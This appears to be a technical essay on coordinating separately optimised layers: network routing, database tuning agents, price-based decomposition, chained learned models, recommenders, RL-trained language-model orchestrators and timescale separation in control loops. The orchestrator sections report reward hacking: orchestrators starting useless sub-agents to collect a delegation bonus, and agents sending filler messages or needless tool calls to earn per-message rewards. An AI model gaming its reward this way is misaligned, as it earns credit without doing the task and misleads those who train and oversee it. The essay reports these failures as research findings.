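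The routing layer, however, chose the route with the fewest links, regardless of their speed. Suppose two radios are 240 metres apart, with others in between. A direct link at 2 megabits per second needs 500 microseconds to send 1,000 bits. Three links of 80 metres at 11 megabits per second need 273 microseconds in total, but the routing layer would choose the direct link.

Kawadia and Kumar attribute the loss to these low data rates, but that may not be the whole explanation. If the 18 radios were spread over the full 1,500 metres of the simulated area, neighbours were 88 metres apart. The longest usable link then skipped one radio and ran at 5.5 megabits per second. It covered twice the distance of a hop between neighbours at half the speed, so sending data took the same time on either path. Interference probably contributed, since fewer other radios can send during a long-range transmission.

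A routing layer that counted transmission time instead of links could have used the adaptive links well, but changing either layer alone does not help. Switching the routing layer first has no effect, because counting time gives the same routes as counting links when every link runs at the same speed, and adding adaptation first lowers throughput. Only the two changes together could beat the throughput without adaptation, and the simulations did not include that combination. Kawadia and Kumar also say that they picked these examples because they could construct scenarios in which the examples do harm. The results prove that a reasonable improvement in one layer can halve the throughput of the whole system, but not that it often does.

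### Database tuning by separate agents

The best evidence involving learned agents comes from databases, whose speed depends on choices in several layers of software. Knobs are general settings, such as the amount of memory reserved for recently used data. An index lets the database find rows without reading a whole table. Query options control how the database runs a particular query, including whether it may use an index. Researchers have built separate learned agents for each kind of choice. An agent tries a configuration, times a sample of queries, and uses the result to pick the next configuration.

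Zhang, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *The Holon Approach for Simultaneously Tuning Multiple Components*, traced how agents that each tune one layer can get stuck. An index tuner and a query-option tuner took turns on Q26c, a query from the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), a set of 113 queries that are hard for a database to plan. On each turn, the tuner added branches to a tree of possible configurations, kept the branch that made the query fastest given the other tuner's current choice, and cut the others. The two tuners settled on index set I1 with query options H1. The fastest combination was I2 with H2, but a tuner had already cut the branch leading to it because the first step looked worse.

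Their own system, Proto-X, changes knobs, indexes and query options in a single step. It first trains a neural network to place similar changes close together on a kind of map, where "similar" means that they alter the same things or have about the same estimated benefit. It then works in a loop:

1. One network picks a point on the map, given the current state of the database.
2. The system lists valid combined changes near that point.
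3. A second network picks the most promising one.
4. The system applies the change, runs the queries and uses the measured time to update both networks.

The map makes the enormous number of combinations manageable, because one trial also provides information about its neighbours.

The researchers gave each method four 30-hour attempts to tune the PostgreSQL database. The table shows the total run time, in seconds, of the best configuration from those attempts. TPC-H and DSB are other sets of analytical queries.

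| Method | JOB | TPC-H | DSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based knob tuner, then a simple index adviser | 162 | 154 | 116 |
| Rule-based knob tuner, then a quick index search, then a query-option tuner | 77 | 81 | 43 |
| The same sequence with a wider index search | 78 | 72 | 40 |
| UDO (learned; indexes first, then knobs) | 189 | 144 | 188 |
| UniTune (learned agents that take turns) | 132 | 176 | 117 |
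| UniTune with query options added | 126 | 250 | 98 |
| Proto-X (learned; everything together) | 36 | 66 | 31 |

On JOB, Proto-X reached 36 seconds, which the paper gives as 42 seconds better than the next best method. That method ran three separate tuners in sequence, the first of which follows fixed rules. The older learned systems did much worse than this sequence. Proto-X's gain varied widely between benchmarks. On TPC-H, it was only 8% faster than the best sequence, and on a benchmark of many short transactions, its throughput was 7% higher than that of its closest rivals.

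These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint tuning, because the methods had different options to choose from. On JOB, for example, Proto-X had 2,740 possible indexes and UniTune had 59. A more informative experiment compared Proto-X's normal joint tuning with a version that tuned one component at a time, switching every 30 or 60 minutes. On JOB, joint tuning averaged 39 seconds, while the alternating version averaged 148 seconds with 30-minute turns and 124 with 60-minute turns. On DSB, the averages were 33, 47 and 49 seconds, respectively.

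The explanation for the JOB result is almost exactly the two-by-two trap. If the query tuner has disabled index use, the index tuner builds an index, measures no benefit and discards it. In some attempts, the tuners that took turns added no indexes.

Joint tuning also needed a lot of help. At every step, Proto-X tries the query options its agent picks, those from the previous step, those the database's built-in planner would choose, and some that reflect expert knowledge, then keeps whichever works best for each query. Without this help, every 10-hour attempt to tune TPC-H ended at 250 seconds, far worse than the 154 seconds of the simplest hand-written method. With all of it, the average was 68 seconds. The agent could in principle have found the good combinations by itself, but it did not do so in the time available.

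### Agents that take turns and share information

A different team, Zhang, Chang and colleagues, introduced UniTune in *A Unified and Efficient Coordinating Framework for Autonomous DBMS Tuning* (2022) to keep the existing specialised agents and make them work together. Before an agent's turn, UniTune gives it the database's internal measurements, which describe the conditions the other agents have created. The agent can then learn that a setting works well under some conditions and badly under others.

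UniTune also decides which agent gets the next 20 minutes. It uses each agent's last seven turns to estimate how much another turn is likely to help, and adds some randomness so that a neglected agent can still be chosen. It ignores older results because an agent's gains usually shrink as it runs out of improvements. On JOB, UniTune gave most of the early turns to the index agent and spread the later ones more widely.

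To compare it with the true optimum, the team used one TPC-H query and few enough options to test all 20,412 combinations.

| Method | Search time (hours) | Query time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 581.41 |
| Every combination | 934.4 | 27.11 |
| UniTune | 2.6 | 27.32 |
| UniTune with equal turns in a fixed rotation | 3.8 | 27.32 |
| UDO | 3.1 | 29.87 |
| Best single pass (indexes, queries, knobs) | 4.6 | 29.76 |

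Alternating between the layers came within 1% of the optimum here, and even a single pass came within 10%. Separate optimisation therefore doesn't always end far from the optimum, but checking whether it has can take far more work than the optimisation itself.

In the earlier example, both layers would remain at 10 seconds even with UniTune's messages. The messages describe what the other agents have done, but not what they would do if the receiving agent changed its configuration. An agent also keeps a new configuration only if it beats the best so far while everything else stays fixed.

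Experiments with UniTune gave the opposite result from those with Proto-X. On the JOB benchmark, two agents that took turns on knobs and indexes found better configurations than one agent that searched both together. The joint agent used a standard statistical search method and had no information about which changes were similar. With 10 possible values for each of 50 knobs, and 59 indexes to build or leave out, it had 10⁵⁰ × 2⁵⁹ combinations to search. Both results can be right, because taking turns misses combinations that need simultaneous changes, while a joint search may run out of time before finding them. Which approach does better depends on the workload and on how well the joint agent can generalise from one trial to the next.

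The newest system, EvoTune, avoids part of this choice by first deciding which components are worth tuning together (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *From Blind Search to Memory-Aware Evolution*). It handles knobs, indexes, query options and query rewriting. For each slow query, a small trained model estimates which components are causing the delay. If the small model fails, a language model analyses the query and how the database executed it, and EvoTune sometimes picks components at random. Another language-model agent then uses results from earlier trials to propose changes to the selected components.

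EvoTune, given 30 hours of tuning, reduced average query time compared with earlier systems by 20.3% on JOB, 44.5% on TPC-H and 27.7% on a third benchmark, TPC-DS. Proto-X had been the strongest of the earlier systems on JOB and TPC-H. On seven queries with known problems in their indexes and knobs, Proto-X improved faster when the researchers restricted it to those two components. Tuning every component together can therefore be too broad, even for a system designed to do it.

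When a change to a component fails to help, the component may not matter, or the agent may not yet have found the right combination. Hong and colleagues leave these ambiguous failures out when they retrain EvoTune's small model, rather than treating them as proof that the component is irrelevant. This gave the most accurate diagnoses of the versions they compared, at 91.5%. Without its random choices, EvoTune improved quickly at first and then got stuck.

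Another recent system, Booster, retrieves past tuning results for similar queries and gives them to a language model. In Hong and colleagues' tests on JOB, Booster did worse than Proto-X when it started with no history, but when it started with the results of a 12-hour Proto-X run, it did better. A record of joint experiments can evidently provide information that an agent has trouble discovering by itself.

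### Prices between layers

Layers can be optimised separately without making the whole system perform worse. *Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang, Low and colleagues, 2007) surveys a large body of theory on networks in which each layer solves its own problem and the results add up to the best solution for the whole. The layers coordinate through "prices", which are numbers that express how scarce each resource is.

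A small network shows how this works. Two users send data at rates x₁ and x₂, each over their own radio link. An upper layer sets the rates. A lower layer divides a fixed amount of transmission power between the links, which gives them capacities c₁ and c₂. Suppose that capacity grows with the square root of power, so that the limit on power becomes c₁² + c₂² ≤ 100². The operator values the first user's traffic more and wants to

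maximise 16·ln(x₁) + 9·ln(x₂), with x₁ ≤ c₁ and x₂ ≤ c₂.

The logarithm means that each extra unit of speed is worth less than the one before. Now replace the two capacity limits with prices λ₁ and λ₂, which charge for traffic and pay for capacity:

16·ln(x₁) + 9·ln(x₂) + λ₁·(c₁ − x₁) + λ₂·(c₂ − x₂).

The terms can be regrouped as

[16·ln(x₁) − λ₁·x₁] + [9·ln(x₂) − λ₂·x₂] + [λ₁·c₁ + λ₂·c₂].

Each bracket contains the decisions of only one user or one layer, so for given prices the problem splits into three. Setting the derivative of the first bracket to zero gives x₁ = 16/λ₁, and doing the same for the second gives x₂ = 9/λ₂. The lower layer maximises the third bracket by providing capacities in the same ratio as the prices, which requires no information about who the users are or how much the operator values them.

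The prices themselves follow a simple rule. Each link compares its traffic with its capacity and sets

new λ = old λ + α·(x − c),

where α is a small step size and the price never falls below zero. Suppose both prices start at 0.1. The users want to send at 160 and 90, but the lower layer gives each link a capacity of 71. Both links are overloaded, the first much more than the second, so its price rises faster. The prices settle at 0.2 and 0.15. The users then send at 80 and 60, and the lower layer provides exactly those capacities. A central planner who chose all four numbers together would arrive at the same answer.

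Without prices, the lower layer might maximise total capacity. It would give each link about 71, which would raise the total from 140 to 141 but lower the operator's objective by as much as if both users had lost 2% of their speed.

This is still a control loop, and the step size α is part of its gain. With fixed capacities, the prices in this example settle if α is below 0.005. Because the lower layer also responds to the prices, the limit drops to 0.0025. A step size that is safe when only one layer adjusts can be too large when both do, as with the two controllers that each corrected the whole of the same error.

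The Internet already uses something close to this method. Chiang and colleagues describe research showing that TCP, the hand-written protocol that controls the speed of most Internet traffic, behaves as if it were solving such a problem. Lost packets or queueing delays are the signal senders use to detect congestion, so the links need not send extra messages. Engineers used the theory to design FAST TCP, which used 95% of the available bandwidth in a transatlantic test at 1 gigabit per second, while the standard Linux version of TCP averaged 19%.

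### When prices stop working

Chiang and colleagues list three properties that make this separation possible. The objective has to be a sum of terms that each depend on one participant's decisions. The shared limits also have to be sums, like the total traffic on a link. The best result that prices can achieve has to equal the best possible result. The difference between these two results, called the duality gap, is zero if the problem is convex and some solution satisfies the limits with room to spare. Convexity means, roughly, that a mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed and is at least as good as the two are on average.

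The three-stage service meets these conditions if its operator values each additional answer a little less than the one before. The language model's capacity then has a positive price, while the search engine's and the filter's have a price of zero because neither limits the output. These prices would discourage the useless upgrade and slow the search engine to 60 requests a second. They are valid only for small changes, because the filter also limits the output once the model's capacity reaches 80.

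The two-by-two trap breaks the conditions. Let q be the share of the time that the upper layer uses its new setting, and p the lower layer's share as before. If the layers switch independently, the average run time is

10 + 3q + 2p − 9pq.

The last term contains both layers' decisions, so the problem can't be split by layer. It also isn't convex. The old and new combinations have an average run time of 8 seconds, but if each layer independently uses its new setting half the time, the average is 10.25. Prices based on small changes from the starting point would wrongly discourage both changes, because the upper layer's change alone adds 3 seconds and the lower layer's alone adds 2. A bonus worth more than 3 seconds would make the upper layer switch, and the lower layer would then switch without one. But whoever set the bonus would already have to know that the better combination exists.

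Some violations are easier to repair. If one participant's benefit depends on another's decision, it can keep its own copy of that decision, and a "consistency price" adjusts until the copy and the original agree. If the capacities in a constraint multiply instead of adding, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Chiang and colleagues use logarithms this way for radios that share a channel, where a transmission succeeds only if all the interfering radios are silent. Both methods need a convex problem, and the logarithm method produces one only if the users' benefit levels off quickly enough as their speed rises.

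Database tuning lacks most of these properties. An index either exists or doesn't, and its benefit depends on whether the query options allow the database to use it. AI services have similar choices, such as whether a machine is on or off. When a layer can only choose between extremes, a tiny change in price can make it jump from one to the other. A radio can avoid this by switching between links so quickly that users notice only the average, but a database cannot keep building and deleting an index.

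Learned agents may not meet the theory's assumption that each layer finds its best response to the current prices. A router trained only to shorten waiting times has no input for prices and will ignore them. Its designers would have to include the price in its inputs and its reward, and train it on the range of prices it might encounter. Even then, its response may jump or change direction where the theory needs it to be smooth, and the prices may never settle.

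## Learned models that feed one another

In many systems, one learned model's output is another's input. In llm-d, for example, the router chooses a machine using the latency predictor's estimates. A self-driving car has longer chains, in which one model estimates distances from camera images and others use those distances to find cars and pedestrians. Different teams often train such models separately, and each replaces its own model whenever it has a better one.

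Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that a better model can make the rest of the system worse. Let v be an upstream model and w a downstream model that uses its output. Each has a test loss, a number that is lower when the model makes fewer or smaller errors. A team replaces v with v′, then retrains the downstream model on the new inputs, which produces w′. The change is a self-defeating improvement if

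loss(v′) ≤ loss(v), but loss(w′) > loss(w).

An improvement is self-defeating only if the harm remains after the downstream model is retrained. A downstream model often does badly when its inputs suddenly change, but retraining usually fixes that.

Training all the models together could prevent some of these cases, but it is often impractical. A cloud provider may own one of the models, or the teams may retrain on different schedules. An upstream model may also have thousands of downstream users whose needs conflict.

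### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's error into parts. Four losses are enough to explain the division:

- L₀ is the loss of the best possible system.
- L₁ is the loss of the best conceivable downstream model that works from the upstream model's output.
- L₂ is the loss of the best downstream model of the type in use.
- L₃ is the loss of the downstream model that training actually produced.

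The gap between the actual system and the best possible one is then

L₃ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂).

The bracketed terms are, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. L₀ does not depend on the upstream model, so an upgrade that raises L₃ must raise at least one of these errors.

A more accurate upstream model can increase downstream errors if its output lacks information that the downstream model needs. Suppose an AI service uses predicted run times to reject requests that would take more than 10 seconds. Of every 100 requests, 80 take 2 seconds, 10 take 9 and 10 take 11. The old predictor gives 5 seconds for the short requests and is exactly right about the others, so its average error is 2.4 seconds. The new one is right about the short requests but gives 10 seconds for all the long ones, which cuts its average error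 to 0.2 seconds. The admission model could make every decision correctly with the old predictor, but with the new one it gets at least 10 in 100 wrong however well it is trained, because the 9-second and 11-second requests have the same prediction. Similarly, an image model can get better at separating dogs from cats by giving all dogs nearly the same description, which leaves a later model unable to identify breeds.

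Downstream approximation error rises when the information is present but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Suppose a router should send medium-length prompts to a special machine, but can learn only one cut-off. The old length model predicts 1,000 words for short prompts, 4,000 for medium ones, which is wrong, and 3,000 for long ones. A cut-off at 3,500 separates the medium prompts perfectly. A new model correctly predicts 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so no single cut-off can separate the medium prompts, although two cut-offs could.

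A downstream model's estimation error rises when it could use the upstream model's new output but has too little data to learn how. Suppose the downstream model must learn the best machine for each kind of request from 300 examples. If the upstream model sorts requests into 2 equally common kinds, the downstream model has about 150 examples of each. If a more precise upstream model sorts them into 200 equally common kinds, it has 1.5 examples of each on average, and more than a fifth of the kinds will probably have none.

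A downstream model with two upstream models can also suffer from compatibility error, the part of the upstream error that arises because one upstream model is not the best match for the other. Suppose one model predicts a request's time in the queue, another predicts its processing time, and the downstream model adds them. Both predictions rely on the same uncertain estimate of when processing will start. If that estimate is 2 seconds late, the predicted queueing time is 2 seconds too long and the predicted processing time is 2 seconds too short, so the total is still right. If a team then makes the queueing model exact, the total is off by the processing model's error. That error varies unpredictably from one request to the next, so retraining cannot remove it.

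Compatibility error can also rise because an upgrade makes two models too similar. Suppose hardware, network and software faults are equally common. One model detects hardware and network faults, and a second detects only software faults, so together they detect every fault. If a team replaces the second model with a copy of the first, the second model's detection rate doubles from one third to two thirds, but the pair now misses every software fault.

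### Better distance estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use, on KITTI, a public set of driving images. The upstream model compares the images from two cameras and finds how many pixels each point shifts between them. This shift is called the disparity, and it gives the distance:

distance = C / disparity,

where C depends on the cameras. Two separate models then detect cars and pedestrians from the images and distances. The old upstream model had learned to minimise errors in distance, and the new one errors in disparity. Judged by disparity, the new model was better, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28.

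The table shows how well two types of detector worked after retraining. The scores are average precision in three dimensions, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | With old distance model | With new distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
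| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby ones | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby ones | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The formula for distance explains the result for cars. If C is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes its distance by about 25 centimetres. At 40 metres the disparity is only 10 pixels, and the same error changes the distance by about 4 metres. Training on distance therefore puts most weight on faraway objects, while training on disparity treats a one-pixel error the same at any distance. The new model was better within 20 metres and worse beyond that. Most of the cars were relatively far away, so Wu and colleagues attribute the worse result for cars to a rise in upstream error.

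That cannot explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn a pedestrian's shape. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new distance model helped both detectors, but Point-RCNN still performed only about as well as it had before the upgrade.

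The drop for cars is only about one point, and the figures have no error ranges. Whether the new upstream model counts as an improvement also depends on the test. If the upstream team had measured errors in metres, it might well have kept the old model.

### Recommenders trained in two stages

A system can also perform badly from the start because its stages were trained separately. Many online services choose recommendations in two stages. Several fast models, called nominators, each put forward a candidate from an assigned pool of items. A slower and more accurate model, the ranker, then chooses among the candidates. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, name YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest among the users of this design. They measure regret, which is how much less the chosen item is worth to the user than the best item available:

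regret = (best item − best candidate) + (best candidate − chosen item).

The nominators determine the first bracket, and the ranker determines the second. Hron and colleagues prove that training the ranker by itself is fairly safe, because some learning methods limit its regret no matter how the candidates are selected. The nominators have no such guarantee.

The proof uses a small example. Items A, B and C are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One nominator has only A in its pool, and the other has B and C. To save time, the second nominator uses just two features of each item and predicts the item's value as β₁ times the first feature plus β₂ times the second.

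| Item | Value | First feature | Second feature | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −0.375 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |

An exact fit would need β₂ = −0.25 for A and β₂ = 1 for C. Training on all the items gives the midpoint, 0.375, so the nominator nominates B instead of C. The nominator has the lowest squared error its two features allow, yet even a perfect ranker can then achieve only 0.5. If the nominator picked at random, C would reach the ranker half the time and a perfect ranker would average 0.75.

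Training each nominator only on its own pool solves the problem here. But Hron and colleagues give another example, with four items, in which a nominator picks an item worth 1/6 when trained on its own pool and the best item, worth 1, when trained on all items. More data doesn't help in either case. The nominators are too simple to predict every item's value correctly, so the choice of training data determines which items they get wrong.

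In a live service, nominators also get feedback on an item only when the ranker shows it to a user. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) found that a method for trying out uncertain items that is nearly optimal in a one-stage system can fail in a two-stage one, where its regret may keep growing at a steady rate however long the system runs.

The 2021 paper proposes learning the pools together with the nominators, so that each nominator specialises in items it can predict well. On Amazon product data, learned pools gave better recommendations than random pools in most settings, but not with the smallest training set. This is a weak comparison because careful designers would not use random pools. The researchers also had no production system to test on.

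### Orchestrators that stop delegating

Teams of language-model agents have a similar structure. An orchestrator divides a task, sends sub-agents instructions for each part and combines their answers, so each model's output becomes another's input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn organisations in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents which are safe individually can still form an unsafe team. Developers increasingly train orchestrators by reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting failures follow directly from the reward.

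The most basic failure is that the orchestrator never delegates. Suppose it solves 60% of tasks when it works alone. Early in training, it divides tasks badly, so it solves only 40% when it delegates, though it could reach 80% with practice. A reward of 1 for each correct answer favours working alone, so the orchestrator gets no practice at delegating.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, calls this "serial collapse". Moonshot trained its orchestrator with the reward

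task result + λ₁·(bonus for starting sub-agents) + λ₂·(share of subtasks finished).

In the example, a bonus worth 0.3 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.7, which is more than the orchestrator gets for working alone. But the orchestrator can also earn the bonus by starting sub-agents that have nothing useful to do. The report calls this "spurious parallelism", and a second reward, for finished subtasks, is meant to discourage it. Because an orchestrator could earn that reward with trivial subtasks, Moonshot gradually reduces the weights of both extra rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the task result.

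If the bonuses disappear before delegating succeeds more than 60% of the time, the orchestrator will go back to working alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists this as a known danger and notes that Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing the bonuses.

Moonshot also limits the time a team may take, using a measure that gives no credit for parallel work unless it saves time. For each stage of a task, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41. Splitting the longest job into two equal halves reduces this to 21, while adding ten trivial jobs changes nothing. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, supports measuring time instead of the number of sub-agents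 running at once. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

Moonshot kept the sub-agents fixed during this training because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent was at fault, and because training all the agents together was likely to be unstable. The report shows accuracy and parallelism rising together, but Zhang points out that Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the result. An orchestrator trained this way has learned to work with particular sub-agents, so replacing them with better ones could make the whole system worse.

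Other developers subtract a penalty for delegating from the reward, as *AOrchestra* (2026) does. This discourages pointless sub-agents but makes the first failure more likely. If the penalty is 0.1 in the example, the average early-training reward for delegating drops to 0.3.

Agents can also fail to delegate for reasons other than such a reward. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes a software-optimisation project in which an agent could start a partner but never did. The supervisor then split the work between two agents, and the project's performance score rose from 0.34 to 0.49.

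### When one agent does nearly everything

An orchestrator that delegates may still send nearly every job to the same sub-agent. Suppose half the jobs are coding and half are searches. Agent A succeeds at 80% of coding jobs and 50% of searches, and agent B at 40% and 80%. Sending coding jobs to A and searches to B would succeed 80% of the time. But A would succeed at 65% of all jobs and B at 60%, so an orchestrator that learns only which agent earns more reward on average sends everything to A. It then gets no more data on B. Zhang's survey reports this problem in teams that share one reward and finds no general remedy.

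Researchers have measured a similar failure in learned routers that choose a language model for each question. The comparison is imperfect because these routers mostly learn from labelled examples instead of by trial and error. *LLMRank* (2025) found that many of them send most questions to the best model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested routers on a benchmark with 11 models. When the budget was generous, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4. A router that knew every model's answer in advance, and chose the cheapest model when several answered equally well, would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions.

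To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into the model's average over all questions and a part specific to the question. One router chose the more expensive of two equally good models 97.6% of the time. This rose to 98.6% with only the averages and fell to about half with only the question-specific part. The router had mostly learned which models are good in general. Its training did not favor the cheaper model in a tie, and ties between models with different prices occurred on 94.7% of the questions. Lai and colleagues trained a new router to choose the cheaper model in these ties, which cut costs while keeping quality competitive.

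A router can also favour the weakest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the questions in one test set. The trained router almost always chose it, so 79.3% of its choices were correct even though it used no information about the question. On a set of medical questions, this router's answers were right 39.2% of the time. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised that to about 83.3%.

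Even in a team of two, one agent can end up doing all the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that takes turns with a solver. After training, the solver often returned blanks or copied the planner. Training did not improve the pair's score on 500 mathematics problems, which was 75.0% before and 74.4% afterwards, a difference of only three problems.

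The paper traces this partly to the training method, which divides each turn's effect on learning by the number of turns in the conversation. If one conversation reaches the right answer in 2 turns and another in 6, training reinforces each turn of the short one three times as strongly, other things being equal. A solver that contributes nothing tends to make conversations shorter. The paper argues that short conversations also have an advantage when both fail, but its formula gives the short failure the larger penalty. The bias therefore favours short conversations only if they succeed often enough.

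### Messages written to earn reward

Rewarding individual messages gives each agent more feedback. But if a judge, usually another language model, awards 0.05 for each message that looks helpful, 20 messages of filler earn as much as solving the task. According to Zhang's survey, agents trained with such rewards send more and longer messages. Rewarding each use of a software tool similarly leads to needless tool calls. One remedy is to reward a discussion only when it reaches a resolution. The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the others because the survey describes it without measurements.

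A better reward for a message is the difference it makes to the final result. If the team succeeds 70% of the time with a message and 40% with typical alternatives in its place, the reward is 0.3. Filler gets a reward of zero because replacing it doesn't change the success rate. Zhang describes C3, a method that estimates this difference by substituting other messages. *E³-Orch* (2026) applies a similar idea to the orchestrator, trying several decisions from the same point and comparing the results. The planner-and-solver study uses a measure that takes less computation: how much removing a step changes the probability of the next one. With that and the study's other changes, the pair's score rose to 78.4%.

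Testing alternatives takes more computation as tasks grow. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5's teams can take up to 1,500 steps. Trying eight alternatives at each step would require 12,000 additional partial runs for one task of that length. Zhang suggests training a model to predict the results instead.

### Local rewards tied to the final result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, train such predictive models for AI systems with several different parts, such as a search tool followed by a language model. Each part gets its own local reward, a learned score for its output. The score is aligned if an output with a higher score also leads to a better final result on average. For a part that writes search queries, the method works as follows:

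1. Run the system up to that part and produce two different queries.
2. Run the rest of the system several times with each query and compare the average final results.
3. Train the local reward to give the better query a higher score.
4. Improve the query writer using the local reward, which requires far fewer runs of the whole system.
5. Keep the change only if the final result improves on a small set of test cases.
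6. Collect a few new comparisons and update the local rewards, because the change may have made them inaccurate.

Optimas can handle very different parts, using the local rewards to guide how it rewrites prompts, trains models by reinforcement learning and selects settings. The table compares its final results with those of the best alternative on each task, with leaving the system unchanged counted as an alternative. It also shows how often the local rewards were higher for the better of two outputs.

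| Task | Not optimised | Best alternative | Optimas | Local rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 84.93% |
| Medical questions | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 65.28% |
| Biomedical search | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 76.64% |
| Multi-step questions | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 72.40% |
| Code generation | 36.67 | 36.67 | 38.92 | 90.57% |

The paper reports that Optimas improves on the best alternative by an average of 11.92%, but on two tasks the comparison uses a weaker alternative than the best one in the paper's results. Using the best alternative for every task lowers the average to 10.6%. Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. On code generation, all three other optimisers tested made the system worse.

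When the researchers optimised the same part using local rewards of differing accuracy, the more accurate rewards usually led to better final results. A general-purpose language model that scored outputs after seeing 20 examples was right 49.52% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a capable model to judge each part is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect downstream.

Optimas reduces upstream error, in the sense used for self-defeating improvements, by training each part on what the later parts need. It cannot correct a flawed final measure. On the multi-step questions, for example, the local reward learned to favour short answers because the final score penalised extra words. The local rewards are also wrong in 22% of comparisons on average, so the check in step 5 is still needed.

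The convergence proof for Optimas guarantees only that the method reaches a configuration that no single part can improve by changing alone, so it could still get stuck in the two-layer trap with the 10-second task.

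## Loops that run at different speeds

Coupled controllers disturb each other less when their timescales are well separated. A controller's timescale is the typical time it needs to act and measure the effect. Timescale separation means running one loop so much slower than another that the fast one settles between the slow one's moves. The slow controller can then be designed as if the fast one's behavior were fixed, and the fast controller as if the slow one's instructions were constant. The power controllers of Raghavendra and colleagues depended on this separation, because their stability proof required the server manager to wait until the efficiency controller had settled.

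The separation between two loops' speeds is easy to lose. A software update, a delay or a new kind of load can bring the speeds closer together even if nobody has changed the slow controller.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

Suppose a fast loop moves a quantity x towards a target r and closes a fraction a of the gap at every step:

x' = x + a·(r − x),

where the prime marks the value at the next step. A slow loop moves the target so as to bring x to 0:

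r' = r − b·x.

For example, x might be the difference between a cluster's electricity use and its budget. The cluster's power controller is the fast loop, but its meter is wrong by an unknown amount, so the controller drives x toward r instead of 0. The slow loop corrects the target using the building's accurate meter.

If the power controller were infinitely fast, x would always equal r. The slow rule would become r' = (1 − b)·r, and b = 1 would remove the whole error in one step. The table shows what happens instead when a = 0.2.

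| b | Behaviour of the pair |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Settles without oscillating |
| 0.5 | Oscillates, with each swing about 60% as large as the one before |
| 1 | Oscillates forever, with a cycle of about 14 steps |
| Above 1 | Oscillates with growing swings |

The value of b that looks perfect on paper is the one at which the real pair stops settling.

To find these limits, look for solutions in which x and r are both multiplied by the same number λ at every step. Putting this into the two rules gives

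λ² − (2 − a)·λ + (1 − a + ab) = 0,

and so

λ = 1 − (a ± √(a² − 4ab)) / 2.

The square root is real only if b is at most a/4, which is 0.05 here. Above that, λ is complex, so the pair oscillates. The square of λ's size is then 1 − a + ab, so the swings shrink only if b is below 1. The fast loop takes roughly 1/a steps to close most of a gap and the slow loop takes roughly 1/b, so the slow loop has to take at least four times as long to avoid oscillation. With a = 1, the pair is the same as the autoscaler whose readings were one step old and has the same limits, 0.25 and 1.

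If the slow loop receives x one step late, the pair diverges once b exceeds about 0.52 instead of 1. The limit for avoiding oscillation falls only from 0.05 to 0.045. The delay therefore has little effect on a well-separated pair, but it makes a pair with b = 0.6 diverge when it would otherwise settle.

Slowing the fast loop can also cause trouble. Suppose the slow loop has b = 0.05 and works well with a = 0.2. The power controller's vendor then releases an update that averages the meter readings over a longer period to reduce noise, and a drops to 0.02. To avoid oscillation, b can now be no higher than 0.005. The two loops start to oscillate, each swing about 37% as large as the one before, although the slow loop's code hasn't changed. Its engineers could restore smooth behavior by cutting b to 0.005, but the loop would then take about ten times as long to correct an error.

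### The general result

Mathematicians study such pairs with singular perturbation theory, which also covers systems with many variables and curved responses. In continuous time, with r as the slow state and x as the fast one,

dr/dt = f(r, x)

ε·dx/dt = g(r, x),

where ε is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the faster x moves. The theory splits this system into two easier problems. Hold r still, and let x settle at the value h(r) for which g(r, h(r)) = 0. Then assume that x is always at that value, which leaves the "reduced" system

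dr/dt = f(r, h(r)).

A standard version of the result is that the full system settles exponentially for every ε below some positive limit ε*, provided that

- for every fixed r, the fast part converges exponentially to h(r), and does so at least at some minimum rate whatever r is;
- the reduced system converges exponentially to a resting point;
- f, g and h have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes.

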